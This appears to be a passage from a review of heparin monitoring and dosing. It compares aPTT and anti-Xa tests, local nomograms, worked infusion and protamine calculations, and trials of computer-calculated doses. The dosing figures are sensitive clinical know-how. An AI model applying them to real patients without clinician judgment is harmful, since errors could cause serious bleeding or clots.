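aPTT in seconds = 30 + 100 × anti-Xa level.

In an invented example that illustrates a real problem, an anti-Xa level of 0.3 corresponds to an aPTT of 60 seconds at one hospital, and 0.7 corresponds to 100 seconds, so the therapeutic range is 60 to 100 seconds. A second hospital uses a less sensitive reagent. Its aPTT in seconds is 35 + 60 × anti-Xa level, which gives a range of 53 to 77 seconds. A result of 57 seconds is too low at the first hospital but acceptable at the second, while 85 seconds is acceptable at the first but too high at the second. A program that applies one hospital's range at another can therefore change doses for patients who need no change.

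Published ranges vary. Levine and colleagues used 60 to 85 seconds, and SUNY Downstate uses 60 to 90. The hospital in *Comparative Analysis of Anticoagulation Stability in Critically Ill Patients Receiving Argatroban* uses 40 to 60 or 60 to 80, depending on why the patient needs treatment. This variation reflects both reagents and clinical choices, and nobody can separate the two from the numbers alone.

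The result of calibration depends on which anti-Xa kit the laboratory uses. If the first hospital's kit read 30% too high, its calculated range would be about 53 to 84 seconds instead of 60 to 100. The calibration line also describes an average patient, so it corrects for the reagent but not for one person's high factor VIII or lupus anticoagulant. *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin* adds that laboratories seldom do the calibration, that it has not improved agreement between them, and that no study has shown that it improves outcomes.

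The reference anti-Xa range has little clinical evidence behind it. Researchers first measured heparin by protamine titration, which finds how much protamine is needed to cancel the drug's effect. They chose a range of 0.2 to 0.4 units per milliliter based on animal experiments and patient samples. Levine and colleagues treated 0.35 to 0.67 on the anti-Xa assay as equivalent, and this was later rounded to 0.3 to 0.7. Laboratories now seldom use the kit from Levine's trial, so the range may not mean the same thing on modern kits. No large study has tested whether using this range gives the best outcomes.

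### When the two tests disagree

A 75-kilogram patient with a pulmonary embolism and severe pneumonia might be receiving 1,350 units of heparin an hour. Six hours after the infusion starts, the aPTT is 50 seconds and the anti-Xa level is 0.45. The dose would rise by 150 units an hour under the Downstate nomogram, which uses the aPTT, but stay the same under an anti-Xa nomogram with the usual range.

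If high factor VIII is the cause, the next aPTT may be low again. Suppose the aPTT stays near 50 through five rounds of testing. About a day and a half after treatment began, the heparin rate will have risen by more than half, to 2,100 units an hour. If the heparin level rises in proportion to the dose, the anti-Xa level will by then have reached 0.70, the top of its range. It will probably get there sooner, because the body clears heparin less efficiently at high levels. The next increase would take the patient above the anti-Xa range while the aPTT program still recorded an underdose.

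The anti-Xa result is the better measure of heparin in this patient, but the aPTT is not necessarily wrong. High factor VIII makes blood clot more readily, and the anti-Xa assay does not detect this. A doctor could reasonably argue that such a patient needs more heparin than usual.

The 1994 trial by Levine and colleagues compared dosing by aPTT with dosing by anti-Xa level in patients who had clots in the deep veins, lungs or armpit vein and had needed at least 35,000 units of heparin in the previous 24 hours. Average anti-Xa levels were in range in both groups, so the extra heparin given to the aPTT group mainly lengthened the aPTT. Recurrence was 1.5 percentage points lower in the anti-Xa group, with a confidence interval from 6.7 points in one direction to 8.4 in the other. Four patients in the aPTT group bled, compared with one in the anti-Xa group, and both differences could be due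 to chance.

This is the best evidence for leaving the dose alone when the aPTT is low and the anti-Xa level is in range, but it is one small trial in patients treated for venous clots, and few laboratories now use its kit. Applying the result to someone with sepsis or on ECMO takes some extrapolation. The trial also doesn't show whether to cut the dose or leave it alone in the reverse case, when the aPTT is high and the anti-Xa level is in range.

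Disagreement between paired test results is common in intensive care, occurring at least once in 59% of patients in the study by Halawi and colleagues. These patients had three times the risk of major bleeding (confidence interval 1.2 to 7.8), and 4% of them developed clots within 30 days, compared with none of the rest. The researchers did not adjust the bleeding figure for severity of illness. Liver failure and clotting-factor shortages can cause both disagreement and bleeding, and patients with more paired tests have more chances of a disagreement. Disagreement is therefore better treated as a warning sign than as a cause of bleeding.

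The definition of discordance affects how often it appears. In *Factors Associated With Discordance*, Simms, Carmona and Karam (2026) paired test results from ECMO patients' blood samples drawn within six hours of each other. The heparin level can change substantially in the six hours after a dose adjustment, so some pairs may differ because the level changed between samples. Software that compares the two tests should use the same blood sample for both.

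### When to call it heparin resistance

A program that raises the heparin dose needs a point at which it stops and alerts a clinician. "Heparin resistance" would be an obvious trigger if clinicians agreed on what it meant. *Defining heparin resistance* (2023), an ISTH paper, found that clinicians use the term without specific criteria. In a later survey by Gouin-Thibault and colleagues, about 30% of respondents used a threshold of 35,000 units a day, about 15% used 20 units per kilogram per hour, 28% set no threshold, and the rest used other definitions.

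The daily threshold of 35,000 units makes a poor software alarm because it ignores body weight. At the Downstate form's starting rate of 18 units per kilogram per hour, anyone over about 81 kilograms would exceed it before any adjustment, unless a dose cap applied. A 50-kilogram patient would reach it only at 29 units per kilogram per hour, 60% above the starting rate. An alarm based on units per kilogram would at least account for this difference in weight.

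Gouin-Thibault and colleagues, in a letter also titled *Defining Heparin Resistance*, questioned whether clinicians need a dose threshold when the important step is to find out why the response is poor. *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin* lists things to check, including errors in preparing the infusion, a wrong pump rate, a faulty line and other drugs running through the same line. Staff should also consider sample handling, problems with the assay and heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. Few of these show up in a series of aPTT results. A program could prompt staff to check them, and an anti-Xa test would separate many patients who need more heparin from those whose aPTT is misleading.

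Clinicians can also respond by giving antithrombin, but practice varies widely. In the survey, 22% of respondents used it when the patient's level fell below 60% of normal, and 20% never used it. The 2026 guidance says antithrombin has no proven clinical benefit and may increase bleeding.

### Which test to use

In its May 2026 guidance, as Marks and Bessada summarize it, the ISTH prefers the anti-Xa assay because fewer biological and laboratory factors interfere with it. It specifies kits without dextran sulfate or added antithrombin, and suggests an anti-Xa target of 0.30 to 0.70 for acute clots and for patients with mechanical heart valves. It advises hospitals that use the aPTT to set a local range and take a baseline sample, then switch to anti-Xa if the baseline is above normal.

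The guidance also advises against routinely running both tests, since there is no agreed way to handle conflicting results. Halawi and colleagues suggest, however, that simultaneous tests may help in critically ill patients. For an automated system, a second test would be a useful check on the first, but someone would have to write a rule for disagreements without good evidence to base it on. A sensible compromise would be to run the second test only when the first is hard to explain, and to leave the decision to a clinician if the two conflict.

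The preference for anti-Xa is an expert judgment. ISTH's *Public Comment* page describes a panel of eight experts, a literature review and a period of outside comment that ended in January 2026. The argument about interference is sound, and several studies found that patients monitored by anti-Xa reached the target sooner and needed fewer dose changes. The evidence that anti-Xa monitoring reduces bleeding or clots is much weaker. *Pleiotropic Effects of Heparin* cites a retrospective study of 20,000 cases in which patients monitored by anti-Xa were less likely to need a transfusion, but it also cites a meta-analysis that found no clear difference in bleeding or clots.

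Stago's *Guidances & Recommendations* presents the 2026 guidance as a clear direction to switch from the aPTT to anti-Xa. Stago sells an anti-Xa kit without dextran sulfate, so it has a commercial interest in that reading. *Monitoring unfractionated heparin in ECMO and cardiac surgery* argues that anti-Xa has not been validated well enough in those two settings to serve as the reference. Anti-Xa results can also take longer. *Heparin Anticoagulant Therapy and Its Monitoring* gives a turnaround of 30 to 60 minutes for the aPTT and 30 minutes to four hours for anti-Xa. Heparin has a half-life of about an hour, so a four-hour-old result is a poor basis for adjusting the dose.

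In the ISTH survey, which covered 15 countries between November 2023 and February 2024, before the guidance appeared, 54% of the specialists used anti-Xa and 46% used the aPTT. Nearly half of the respondents worked in France, and all had volunteered, so the figures may not represent hospitals generally. The survey is more convincing as evidence that practice varies. Respondents named six different anti-Xa kits, and those using the aPTT were equally likely to report it in seconds or as a ratio to normal. Only 57% used a nomogram to adjust doses.

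A randomized comparison is under way at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. An earlier version of the trial record, Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Inpatient Monitoring of Unfractionated Heparin*, listed a target of 2,000 patients. By April 2026, the version on Syfrah (2024), a trial-tracking site, listed a target of 700 and an expected finish in July. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

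The trial's main outcome is the time to reach the therapeutic range. Bleeding and clots are secondary outcomes, and a trial of 700 patients can detect only large differences in them. Nurses manage the aPTT protocol and pharmacists manage the anti-Xa protocol, so if the anti-Xa group does better, the pharmacists' management may be part of the reason.

Its entry criteria leave out many of the patients for whom the choice of test matters most. It excludes people on ECMO, anyone with a baseline aPTT above 36 seconds and anyone with a baseline anti-Xa level above 0.3. The two blood-test limits exclude most patients with a lupus anticoagulant or a marked clotting factor deficiency, and many who have recently taken apixaban or rivaroxaban.

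## Dosing protocols and the decisions they leave to clinicians

Hospitals already use a dosing algorithm, the nomogram, which is a table that leads two nurses to the same dose if both follow it correctly. A newer program is worth having only if it does better than the nomogram. *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin* reports that the few nomograms researchers have tested since 1993 are mostly adaptations of one that Raschke and colleagues published that year.

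### A worked example

Empendium's *Protocol of IV unfractionated heparin dose adjustment based on aPTT*, a page in an online medical reference, gives a version of the 1993 table with a therapeutic aPTT range of 46 to 70 seconds. For an 80-kilogram patient with a pulmonary embolism, the first bolus is 6,400 units (80 units per kilogram), and the infusion starts at 1,440 units an hour (18 units per kilogram per hour).

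Suppose the aPTT six hours later is 40 seconds. The nurse finds the row for 35 to 45 seconds, gives a second bolus of 40 units per kilogram (3,200 units) and raises the infusion by 2 units per kilogram per hour (160 units an hour) to 1,600 units an hour.

After another six hours the aPTT is 95 seconds. For any result above 90, the nurse stops the pump for an hour and restarts it 3 units per kilogram per hour lower, which here cuts the rate by 240 units an hour to 1,360.

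The patient is now on less heparin than at the start, when the aPTT was too low. This happens because the table uses only the latest result and the current rate. A doctor who looked at both results might choose a rate near 1,500 units an hour, or might doubt the second result. The infusion rate had risen by only 11%, and little of the second bolus would remain after six hours, so a jump from 40 to 95 seconds suggests a contaminated sample or a change in the patient.

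An aPTT of 80 seconds shows how much the choice of table matters. Under the Empendium table, the nurse cuts the infusion by 160 units an hour. Under the May 2026 protocol at Downstate Health Sciences University, the Brooklyn hospital whose order form appeared earlier, the range is 60 to 90 seconds and the nurse changes nothing. Ventura County Medical Center's *Adult Heparin Drip Protocol*, an older document from California, has a range of 79 to 118 seconds for patients at low risk of bleeding. The same 80-kilogram patient would receive these changes under the three tables (the Downstate column is for intensive care, before rounding):

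| aPTT | Empendium, 46–70 s | Downstate, 60–90 s | Ventura, 79–118 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 3,200-unit bolus, +160 units/h | 2,400-unit bolus, +160 units/h | 3,000-unit bolus, +160 units/h |
| 50 s | no change | +160 units/h | 3,000-unit bolus, +160 units/h |
| 80 s | −160 units/h | no change | no change |
| 95 s | stop 1 hour, then −240 units/h | −160 units/h | no change |

The ranges in which the Empendium and Downstate tables leave the dose unchanged overlap only between 60 and 70 seconds. Some of the variation comes from the differences between laboratory reagents described earlier.

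Ranges also change within a hospital. In January 2026, *Adult Therapeutic Heparin and Enoxaparin Guideline Anticoagulation* (Tanprayoon, 2026) gave Downstate's range as 60 to 80 seconds, so a result of 85 seconds called for a lower dose. By May, the same result called for no change. Downstate also has separate dosing tables for intensive care and the wards. At 40 seconds, an 80-kilogram patient on a ward gets a 3,000-unit bolus and an extra 240 units an hour, both more than the same patient would get in intensive care.

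Small flaws in these documents matter more to a programmer than to a nurse. Downstate's intensive care table has one column for patients of 70 to 79 kilograms and another for those above 80, so a patient of exactly 80 fits neither. For an aPTT of 50 seconds, the increase is 150 units an hour in the first column and 200 in the second. The Empendium table has two upper limits that can conflict. *Weight-Based Heparin Orders*, an order sheet that cites the 1993 trial, puts the top of the range at 70 seconds or 2.3 times the control value. Empendium keeps the 70 seconds but gives 2.5 times control, which would be 75 seconds in a laboratory with a control value of 30 seconds. A result of 73 seconds would then be too high by the first limit but acceptable by the second.

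### The evidence for nomograms

*A standard heparin nomogram for the management of heparin therapy* (1991) compared 50 consecutive patients with venous clots, whose heparin doses were adjusted using a nomogram, with 53 earlier patients treated without it. After 24 hours, 66% of the nomogram group had reached a therapeutic aPTT, against 37% of the earlier patients. After 48 hours, the figures were 81% and 58%. The nomogram group also spent less time with too little or too much anticoagulation. The comparison with earlier patients is weak, since staff may have become more attentive to heparin for other reasons, but the difference is large.

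The trial *The weight-based heparin dosing nomogram compared with a "standard care" nomogram* (1993) randomized 115 patients with venous or arterial clots or unstable angina at hospitals in Phoenix, Arizona, and Rochester, New York. One group started on the weight-based doses in the worked example, and the other on a 5,000-unit bolus and 1,000 units an hour, regardless of weight. Within 24 hours, 60 of 62 patients (97%) in the weight-based group had passed the lower limit of the range, compared with 37 of 48 (77%) in the standard group.

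Clots recurred five times as often in the standard group. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.1 to 21.9, so the true difference could be slight or very large. The only major bleed in the trial was also in the standard group, but one event is almost no evidence about safety.

This trial mainly tested a larger starting dose. An 80-kilogram patient would have started on 34,560 units a day in one group and 24,000 in the other. Both groups used a nomogram, so the trial did not compare a nomogram with a doctor's judgment. The result fits the earlier argument by Smythe and colleagues that low aPTT results predicted recurrence mainly in trials that began with too little heparin.

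A generous dose also makes it easy to pass the lower limit, and a patient whose aPTT rises to 150 seconds still counts as having passed it. The 1993 trial measured the time to enter the range as well, and the weight-based group was faster on that too, but a patient's aPTT can enter the range and then rise above it.

Later studies in ordinary practice found the same pattern. Schurr, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Description and Evaluation of the Implementation of a Weight-Based, Nurse-Driven Heparin Nomogram*, reported on an academic hospital that introduced a nurse-driven nomogram and a new electronic record at the same time. The average time to reach the lower limit fell from 18.7 to 11.7 hours. The share of patients with at least one very high aPTT (120 seconds or more) changed little, from 49.9% to 46.8%.

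*An evaluation of empiric vs. nomogram-based dosing of heparin* (1997) reported a similar outcome in an 11-bed intensive care unit, where nurses took over dosing from physicians and used a weight-based table. Patients reached an aPTT above 60 seconds sooner and with fewer adjustments, but the number of results outside the range did not differ.

### How current protocols perform

Torppey, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic inefficacy of protocol driven intravenous unfractionated heparin infusion*, reviewed 100 patients who had received heparin for more than 24 hours at a hospital in Newark, New Jersey. The hospital had an algorithmic protocol and electronic order sets. Of 263 aPTT tests on the first day, 77 (29%) were in range. On the second day, 40% were in range, 38% below and 22% above.

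The paper's figure of 71% for patients who failed to reach the range within 24 hours is actually the share of tests, and most patients had several. Counting tests also makes control look worse than it was. Staff tested every six hours until a patient had two results in range, so the best-controlled patients dropped out of the later counts. This probably explains part of the fall in the share of tests in range, from 29% at hour 6 to 13% at hour 18.

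Time in therapeutic range is less affected by that problem, and it was also poor in the studies by Ifergan and colleagues and by Mahmud and colleagues described earlier. Even with anti-Xa monitoring, patients can take a long time to reach a therapeutic level. *AntiXa Heparin Dosing Protocol Evaluation at a Large Academic Medical Center* (Ahuja, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of 30 hours under a nurse-run protocol at NYU Langone Health in New York.

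### How much of the difficulty lies in the drug

Staff at NYU adhered to their protocol 85% of the time, so careless use probably does not explain the 30 hours. However, the definition of adherence was lenient, since a case could depart from up to a quarter of the protocol's steps and still count.

In the Newark study, the 29% in range at hour 6 reflects how well a standard starting dose suits different people, because nobody had yet adjusted the dose. After a day or more of adjustment, the share in range had risen by only about 11 points.

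The size of the steps may be part of the reason. If a patient needs 30 units per kilogram per hour, starts at 18, and has an aPTT between 35 and 45 seconds at each check, the Empendium table adds 2 units at a time and the patient reaches the right rate at hour 36. With results below 35 seconds, the steps would be 4 units and the patient would reach that rate by hour 18. Larger steps would help this patient but overshoot in others, and clinicians can't use the table to tell these patients apart beforehand. A program that could predict the requirement from the patient's other data would have an advantage here.

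Comparing heparin with another drug in the same unit helps to separate the effects of the drug from those of the dosing procedure. *Comparative Analysis of Anticoagulation Stability in Critically Ill Patients Receiving Argatroban* is a retrospective study of nine years of patients in the intensive care and step-down unit of Hôpital Montfort in Ottawa. Argatroban blocks thrombin directly, so it does not depend on antithrombin, and inflammation disturbs its effect less than heparin's. Staff adjusted the doses of both drugs using repeated aPTT tests, with targets of 40 to 60 or 60 to 80 seconds.

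Median time in range was 47.5% on heparin and 83.3% on argatroban. More than half of the heparin courses were in range less than half the time, and none of the argatroban courses were. The aPTT and the delay between samples are unlikely to be the whole problem, because they should have affected argatroban as well.

However, the comparison includes 61 courses of heparin but only nine of argatroban, from seven patients. All seven had suspected or confirmed heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, which usually takes days to appear, so they may have been past the most unstable phase of their illness. The mix of targets could also matter, because the median aPTT on argatroban was 52 seconds, which is in range for the lower target but too low for the higher one. The study did not measure bleeding or clots. The comparison makes heparin itself a likely cause of much of the trouble, but the 36-point gap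 is a poor estimate of how much.

The delay between doses and results probably contributes as well. During heart ablation, a catheter treatment for abnormal rhythms, staff can check heparin at the bedside with the activated clotting time. *Implementation of a Standardized Nurse‐Guided Heparinization Protocol Improves Anticoagulation* compared a nurse-led protocol with dosing at the operator's discretion during ablation. More patients reached the target under the protocol, and far fewer overshot it. Ablation patients are not intensive care patients and receive much higher doses, but the protocol did reduce overshoot, as the 1991 nomogram had and the protocol that Schurr and colleagues studied had not.

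### What the table cannot decide

A nomogram guides dosing only after a clinician has decided to give heparin. That can be the hardest decision when a critically ill patient with a pulmonary embolism has just had surgery or has a brain lesion. *Pulmonary Embolism in Critically Ill Patients* advises caution in weighing such risks, because delaying treatment may allow another embolism.

Ventura County Health Care Agency's *Adult Heparin Infusion Protocol* (2022) is unusually explicit about the limits of its dosing table. It rules out anticoagulation within 24 hours of a clot-dissolving drug for stroke, and when doctors suspect heparin-induced thrombocytopenia or disseminated intravascular coagulation. The senior doctor must approve the infusion if the platelet count is below 50,000 or the INR, a clotting test, is above 1.5.

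Clinicians must also choose the drug. Torppey and colleagues judged that 80 of their 100 patients could have had low-molecular-weight heparin, which needs no nomogram. They excluded only patients with poor kidney function, those on dialysis and those with an invasive procedure within 24 hours, and they worked from charts, so they may have missed good reasons for giving some of the 80 unfractionated heparin. The proportion would surely be lower in intensive care. *Prescriber perceptions of the safety and efficacy of unfractionated heparin* (Green, Edmunds and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with senior doctors, describes the choice as complex, with little direction from guidelines.

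Clinicians also have to choose the intensity of treatment before they use a dosing table. UW Health (2023), at the University of Wisconsin, has a gradual nomogram for patients at raised risk of bleeding, among others. The Ventura protocol has three tables, with anti-Xa targets of 0.3 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.55 and 0.3 to 0.45, and the choice between them depends on a doctor's estimate of bleeding risk. For an 80-kilogram patient with a level of 0.65, the nurse makes no change under the first table and cuts the infusion by 80 units an hour under the second. Under the third, the nurse stops the pump for an hour and then cuts the rate by 160 units an hour.

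#### The bolus

A 6,400-unit bolus delivers as much heparin as nearly four and a half hours of infusion at 1,440 units an hour. It speeds up treatment, but staff can reverse it only with protamine. The Ventura protocol omits the bolus after a stroke and for patients who are hypothermic, have just had surgery or an injury, are at the highest bleeding risk, or are switching from a full dose of enoxaparin, a low-molecular-weight heparin. Downstate lets the prescriber decide whether to give a bolus.

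#### Procedures

Under the Ventura protocol, doctors may stop heparin four to six hours before surgery and restart it 12 to 24 hours afterward, once there is no sign of bleeding. They can restart sooner if the risk of clotting is high. If the pump has been off for more than an hour, a doctor has to write a new order before the nurse can resume the infusion, normally at a rate that worked before the pause.

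This rule helps prevent the error described earlier, in which a sample drawn after a pause gives a low result and the nomogram raises a rate that was already correct. The older Ventura document warns that such increases lead to supratherapeutic results.

#### Bleeding and falling platelets

If a patient has a major bleed, Downstate's guideline is to stop anticoagulation at once, whatever the aPTT. Protamine can then neutralize the heparin, at 1 milligram for every 100 units received in the previous two to three hours. Three hours of infusion at 1,440 units an hour is 4,320 units, which calls for about 43 milligrams of protamine. If the bleeding starts two hours after the first bolus, the bolus and infusion total 9,280 units, and the same formula gives 93 milligrams. Tanprayoon limits a single dose to 50 milligrams because too much protamine can itself worsen bleeding.

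Slower bleeding is harder to recognize. Nurses using the Ventura protocol call a doctor if hemoglobin falls by more than "2 mg/dL", almost certainly a mistake for 2 g/dL. Nurses will read it as intended, but a program that used the figure literally would raise an alarm at practically any fall in hemoglobin, because the threshold would be a thousand times too low.

Nurses also call if platelets fall by 30% from baseline or drop below 100,000, and a clinician then has to judge whether heparin is the cause. A fall from 300,000 to 200,000 meets the first condition even though the count is still normal. In the older Ventura protocol, a 30% fall was a reason to consider stopping heparin, and a 50% fall a reason to stop it.

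#### Implausible results

Some of this judgment can go into the rule. The University of Washington's *Provider Managed Intravenous Heparin Protocol PTT Monitoring* treats any aPTT above 200 seconds as possibly false. If staff drew the blood less than six hours after a bolus or dose change, they continue the infusion and repeat the test at the proper time. Otherwise they stop heparin and repeat the test immediately. If the second result is below 200, they return to the ordinary table.

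A program could easily follow these steps if it knew when the sample was drawn. But the threshold catches only extreme errors. A contaminated sample that reads 140 seconds is accepted as a real result, so the heparin infusion is paused for 30 or 60 minutes and its rate is reduced. The jump from 40 to 95 seconds in the worked example would not trigger a repeat test either.

### Who adjusts the dose

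In a nurse-managed protocol, a doctor orders the nomogram once and nurses make each change under it, whereas in a provider-managed protocol, a doctor or other prescriber must order every change. Downstate uses a nurse-managed protocol in intensive care and a provider-managed one on its wards, where nurses tell the prescriber when they have drawn the blood, and the prescriber has to look up the result and enter a new order. That extra step takes time, but it also gives the prescriber a chance to notice that the nomogram does not suit the patient.

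Hospitals can move a patient between prescriber-managed and nurse-managed dosing. If a patient has recently taken a factor Xa inhibitor tablet, UW Medicine's *UWMC DOAC to Heparin Transition Guidelines* (2023) generally has prescribers adjust heparin by the aPTT until the drug no longer distorts the anti-Xa result, which is expected to take 24 to 72 hours. The patient then moves to the nurse-managed anti-Xa protocol. At Vanderbilt, a nurse-managed order can begin at a custom rate, for instance when a patient arrives from another hospital already on heparin, according to VUMC News.

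Most nurse-managed protocols also need a rule for when the nurse calls for help. Ventura's nurses call after two results in a row above the range or three below it, so that a doctor can consider a dose outside the table. They also call if the rate exceeds 25 units per kilogram per hour, which is 2,000 units an hour at 80 kilograms. With samples every six hours, a patient whose results are low from the start may wait 18 hours for a doctor's review. The limits are sensible but seem to be based on expert judgment, and *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin* still lists validating nomograms as future work.

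The studies do not show whether nurses or doctors should adjust heparin doses. When the 11-bed intensive care unit handed dosing to its nurses, it also introduced a weight-based table and larger starting rates. Any of these three changes could have brought patients into the target range sooner.

There is good reason to distrust unaided dosing. Balcezak, Krumholz and colleagues (2000), in *Utilization and Effectiveness of a Weight-Based Heparin Nomogram*, followed 747 patients at a large New England teaching hospital where doctors could use a computerized weight-based protocol or choose the dose themselves. By 24 hours, 79% of the protocol patients had passed the lower limit of the target range, compared with 56% of the others. About 40% of both groups had at least one result above the range within three days. Patients were not randomized, and fewer of those on the protocol had a heart attack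 diagnosis, but protocol patients still passed the lower limit faster after adjustment for diagnosis, age and sex.

Doctors used the protocol for only 9% of patients. One of the investigators lectured the residents on its advantages and showed them their own hospital's results, but this made no difference. Of 23 residents who said they preferred their own dosing, ten did not believe the protocol could reach a therapeutic aPTT as quickly as they could. Five had trouble getting patients' weights, and five found the protocol too hard to understand.

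Those ten residents were probably wrong about choosing a dose and changing it promptly, which a table does well. Balcezak and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors started with too little heparin, were slow to order or act on tests, and sometimes responded to a result in the wrong way. A doctor who overrides the nomogram because the dose looks high is likely to repeat the mistake of giving too little. A doctor who overrides it because the patient is bleeding, or because the nurse drew the sample from the heparin line, is using information that the table doesn't include. None of these studies tracked patient outcomes after either kind of override.

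## Trials of computer-calculated heparin doses

A dose-calculating program, unlike a nomogram, estimates how each patient responds to heparin, then calculates the rate that should reach the target. Researchers began testing such programs on patients in the early 1990s. There have been few trials, and most enrolled heart patients rather than the wider mix found in intensive care.

### How a program calculates a dose

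*Computerized advice on drug dosage to improve prescribing practice*, a Cochrane review by Gillaizeau, Chan and colleagues (2013), describes the usual design of dosing programs. The program contains a mathematical model of how the body handles the drug, initially based on population averages. For a drug like heparin, the model also needs a second part that links the drug level to its effect.

In the simplest version, the level during a steady infusion depends on clearance, the volume of plasma the body clears of heparin each hour:

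level = infusion rate ÷ clearance

The aPTT then rises in a straight line with the level:

aPTT = baseline aPTT + slope × level

Putting the two together gives the dose:

infusion rate = clearance × (target aPTT − baseline aPTT) ÷ slope

This example uses invented but plausible averages for an 80-kilogram patient: a heparin clearance of 3.6 liters an hour, a baseline clotting time of 30 seconds, and an increase of 100 seconds for each unit of heparin per milliliter. A target of 70 seconds requires a level of 0.4 units per milliliter, or 400 units per liter, so the program starts the infusion at 1,440 units an hour, which equals the usual 18 units per kilogram an hour.

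Six hours later the aPTT is only 50 seconds, which implies a level of 0.2 and a clearance of 7.2 liters an hour, twice the average. If the program relied on that result alone, it would double the infusion rate. But a single result may be wrong, so most programs use Bayesian estimation, which balances the new result against what is typical of other patients. The program looks for the clearance that makes this sum as small as possible:

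((clearance − average clearance) ÷ spread between patients)² + ((measured aPTT − predicted aPTT) ÷ typical test error)²

The first term penalizes a clearance far from the average, and the second penalizes one that doesn't fit the blood test result. Each new test adds another term like the second, so the patient's own results gradually outweigh the average. If the program's estimate is halfway between the average and the value that best fits the result, at 5.4 liters an hour, the new rate is 2,160 units an hour. Under the Downstate table, the nurse would have set the rate at 1,600.

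The larger step helps a patient who clears heparin quickly. But one aPTT cannot distinguish fast clearance from plasma that responds weakly to heparin, as it can when factor VIII is high. If the plasma is responding weakly, clearance is still 3.6 liters an hour, and 2,160 units an hour produces an anti-Xa level of 0.6. Doubling the rate would have produced 0.8, above the usual range. The program shares this weakness with the nomogram and may reach the high dose sooner.

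A fuller version of the model also follows the level over time:

level after t hours = final level + (starting level − final level) × e^(−clearance × t ÷ volume)

Volume here is the amount of fluid the drug appears to spread through. With this equation and the actual times, a program can interpret a sample drawn three hours after a dose change or just after a pause in the infusion.

A calculated dose is reliable only if the model fits the doses in use. In *Development of a population pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model of a single bolus dose*, Al-Sallami, Newall and colleagues fitted equations like these to 64 children who had received one large dose of heparin during a heart catheter procedure. The model described those children well, but clearance varied between them by about 50% and the slope by 64%, so an average is a poor guide to any one patient.

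The researchers then used the model to simulate ordinary infusions, and it predicted a mean aPTT of 380 seconds, compared with the 50 to 80 seconds normally seen in children on such infusions. In the model, reaching 65 seconds required only 2.4 units per kilogram per hour, about an eighth of the recommended rate. A program that took its starting doses from this model would have left children almost untreated until the first blood test. Al-Sallami and colleagues report this failure and suggest that the response to heparin is not linear across such different doses. The same caution applies to *Pharmacokinetic/pharmacodynamic model for unfractionated heparin dosing during cardiopulmonary bypass* (2017), which used data from 50 heart surgery patients and aimed at a program that could refit itself to each patient.

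### The randomized trial of 1994

In 1994, Kershaw and colleagues reported on 131 patients who received computer-assisted heparin doses. *A prospective randomized comparison of the accuracy of computer-assisted versus GUSTO nomogram--directed* (Mungall, Anbe and colleagues, 1994) is the only randomized heparin trial among the 42 in the Cochrane review. It included 51 patients at two Michigan hospitals who had had a heart attack and received a clot-dissolving drug. After this treatment, too little heparin can let the artery block again.

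In a trial of 51 patients, pharmacists used a Bayesian program to dose 25, and doctors dosed the other 26 with the nomogram from GUSTO, a large heart attack trial. The target was an aPTT of 1.5 to 2.5 times the patient's baseline, and staff measured it every six to eight hours on the first day. In the computer group, 94% of first-day results were at or above 1.5 times baseline, compared with 78% in the nomogram group.

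The trial gives good evidence that the program avoided low results, but its measure ignores high ones. The mean ratio on the first day was 2.5, the top of the range, with a standard deviation of 1.4, which means many results must have been too high. Each patient contributed several results, so the number of tests overstates the trial's size. Pharmacists ran one method and doctors the other, so some of the difference may be due to the staff rather than the method.

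Bleeding occurred in one patient in the computer group (4.2%) and two in the nomogram group (7.7%). One more bleed in the computer group would have erased the difference. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.1% to 21% for the computer group and from 1% to 25% for the nomogram group. A trial would need roughly 700 patients in each group to detect a true difference of this size reliably. With about 25 in each, this trial could reliably detect harm only if the program had raised the bleeding rate to around 40%. It therefore rules out a very large increase in bleeding but provides almost no other evidence about safety.

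By day 3, patients needed an average of 1,380 units of heparin an hour, up from 1,110 on day 1, even though their mean aPTT ratio had fallen to 1.9. A program that fitted its model on day 1 and then stopped updating it would have given too little heparin by day 3.

Gillaizeau and colleagues also pooled the anticoagulant trials and found about a third fewer clots with computerized advice (rate ratio 0.68, interval 0.49 to 0.94), with no clear difference in bleeding. Fourteen of the 15 trials tested tablets such as warfarin, which doctors adjust over days or weeks, so the reduction should not be credited to heparin programs.

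### From the program back to a table

Work published in 1998 raised the question of whether hospitals needed a computer at the bedside. The researchers modeled the heparin response of 41 patients with unstable angina or a heart attack and derived a formula that calculated the starting dose from patient characteristics. They then treated 110 more patients, using the formula for the starting dose and a computer program for later adjustments. Finally, they wrote a nomogram that reproduced the program's decisions, and nurses used it.

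Among the original 41 patients, 32% of aPTT ratios were in range after the first 24 hours, and the rest were split almost evenly between too high and too low. With the program, 85% were between 1.5 and 2.5 at 24 hours, and the nomogram, a table produced by the program, gave similar results in 310 further patients. The groups were treated in succession and not randomized, so care may have improved for other reasons. Still, if the nomogram did about as well as the program, most of the gain probably came from better doses for typical patients and not from refitting the model to each one. The nomogram is also much easier to check than the program.

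### PARAGON-A

The largest trial, PARAGON-A, was designed mainly to study lamifiban, a drug that blocks platelets. *An Automated Strategy for Bedside aPTT Determination and Unfractionated Heparin Infusion Adjustment* covers the 1,275 patients assigned to heparin. Bedside devices measured the aPTT but showed staff only a coded value. A central computer decoded it and sent back a command to change the dose. Staff therefore could not use the aPTT to question the command. This makes the trial closer to automatic dosing than any of the others, though people still set the pumps.

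The median aPTT was within the target range of 50 to 70 seconds at six hours and stayed there throughout the infusion. But only 33.6% of patients were in range at six hours, and only 40% of all results were in range. Even after a patient had reached the target, only 42% of later results were in range.

The median result can be on target even when many patients are out of range, because high and low results cancel out. A patient at 35 seconds and another at 85 average 60, although the first has little anticoagulation and the second has too much. Suppose the six-hour results followed a bell curve centered on 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 23 seconds. About a third of patients would be below 50 seconds, a third in range and a third above 70. To get 80% of patients into range, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 8 seconds. Changing everyone's dose by the same amount would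 not help, since the average is already right.

For the same invented patients, the share would have been 67% instead of 34% if the trial had used Mungall and colleagues' measure, which counted only results above the lower limit.

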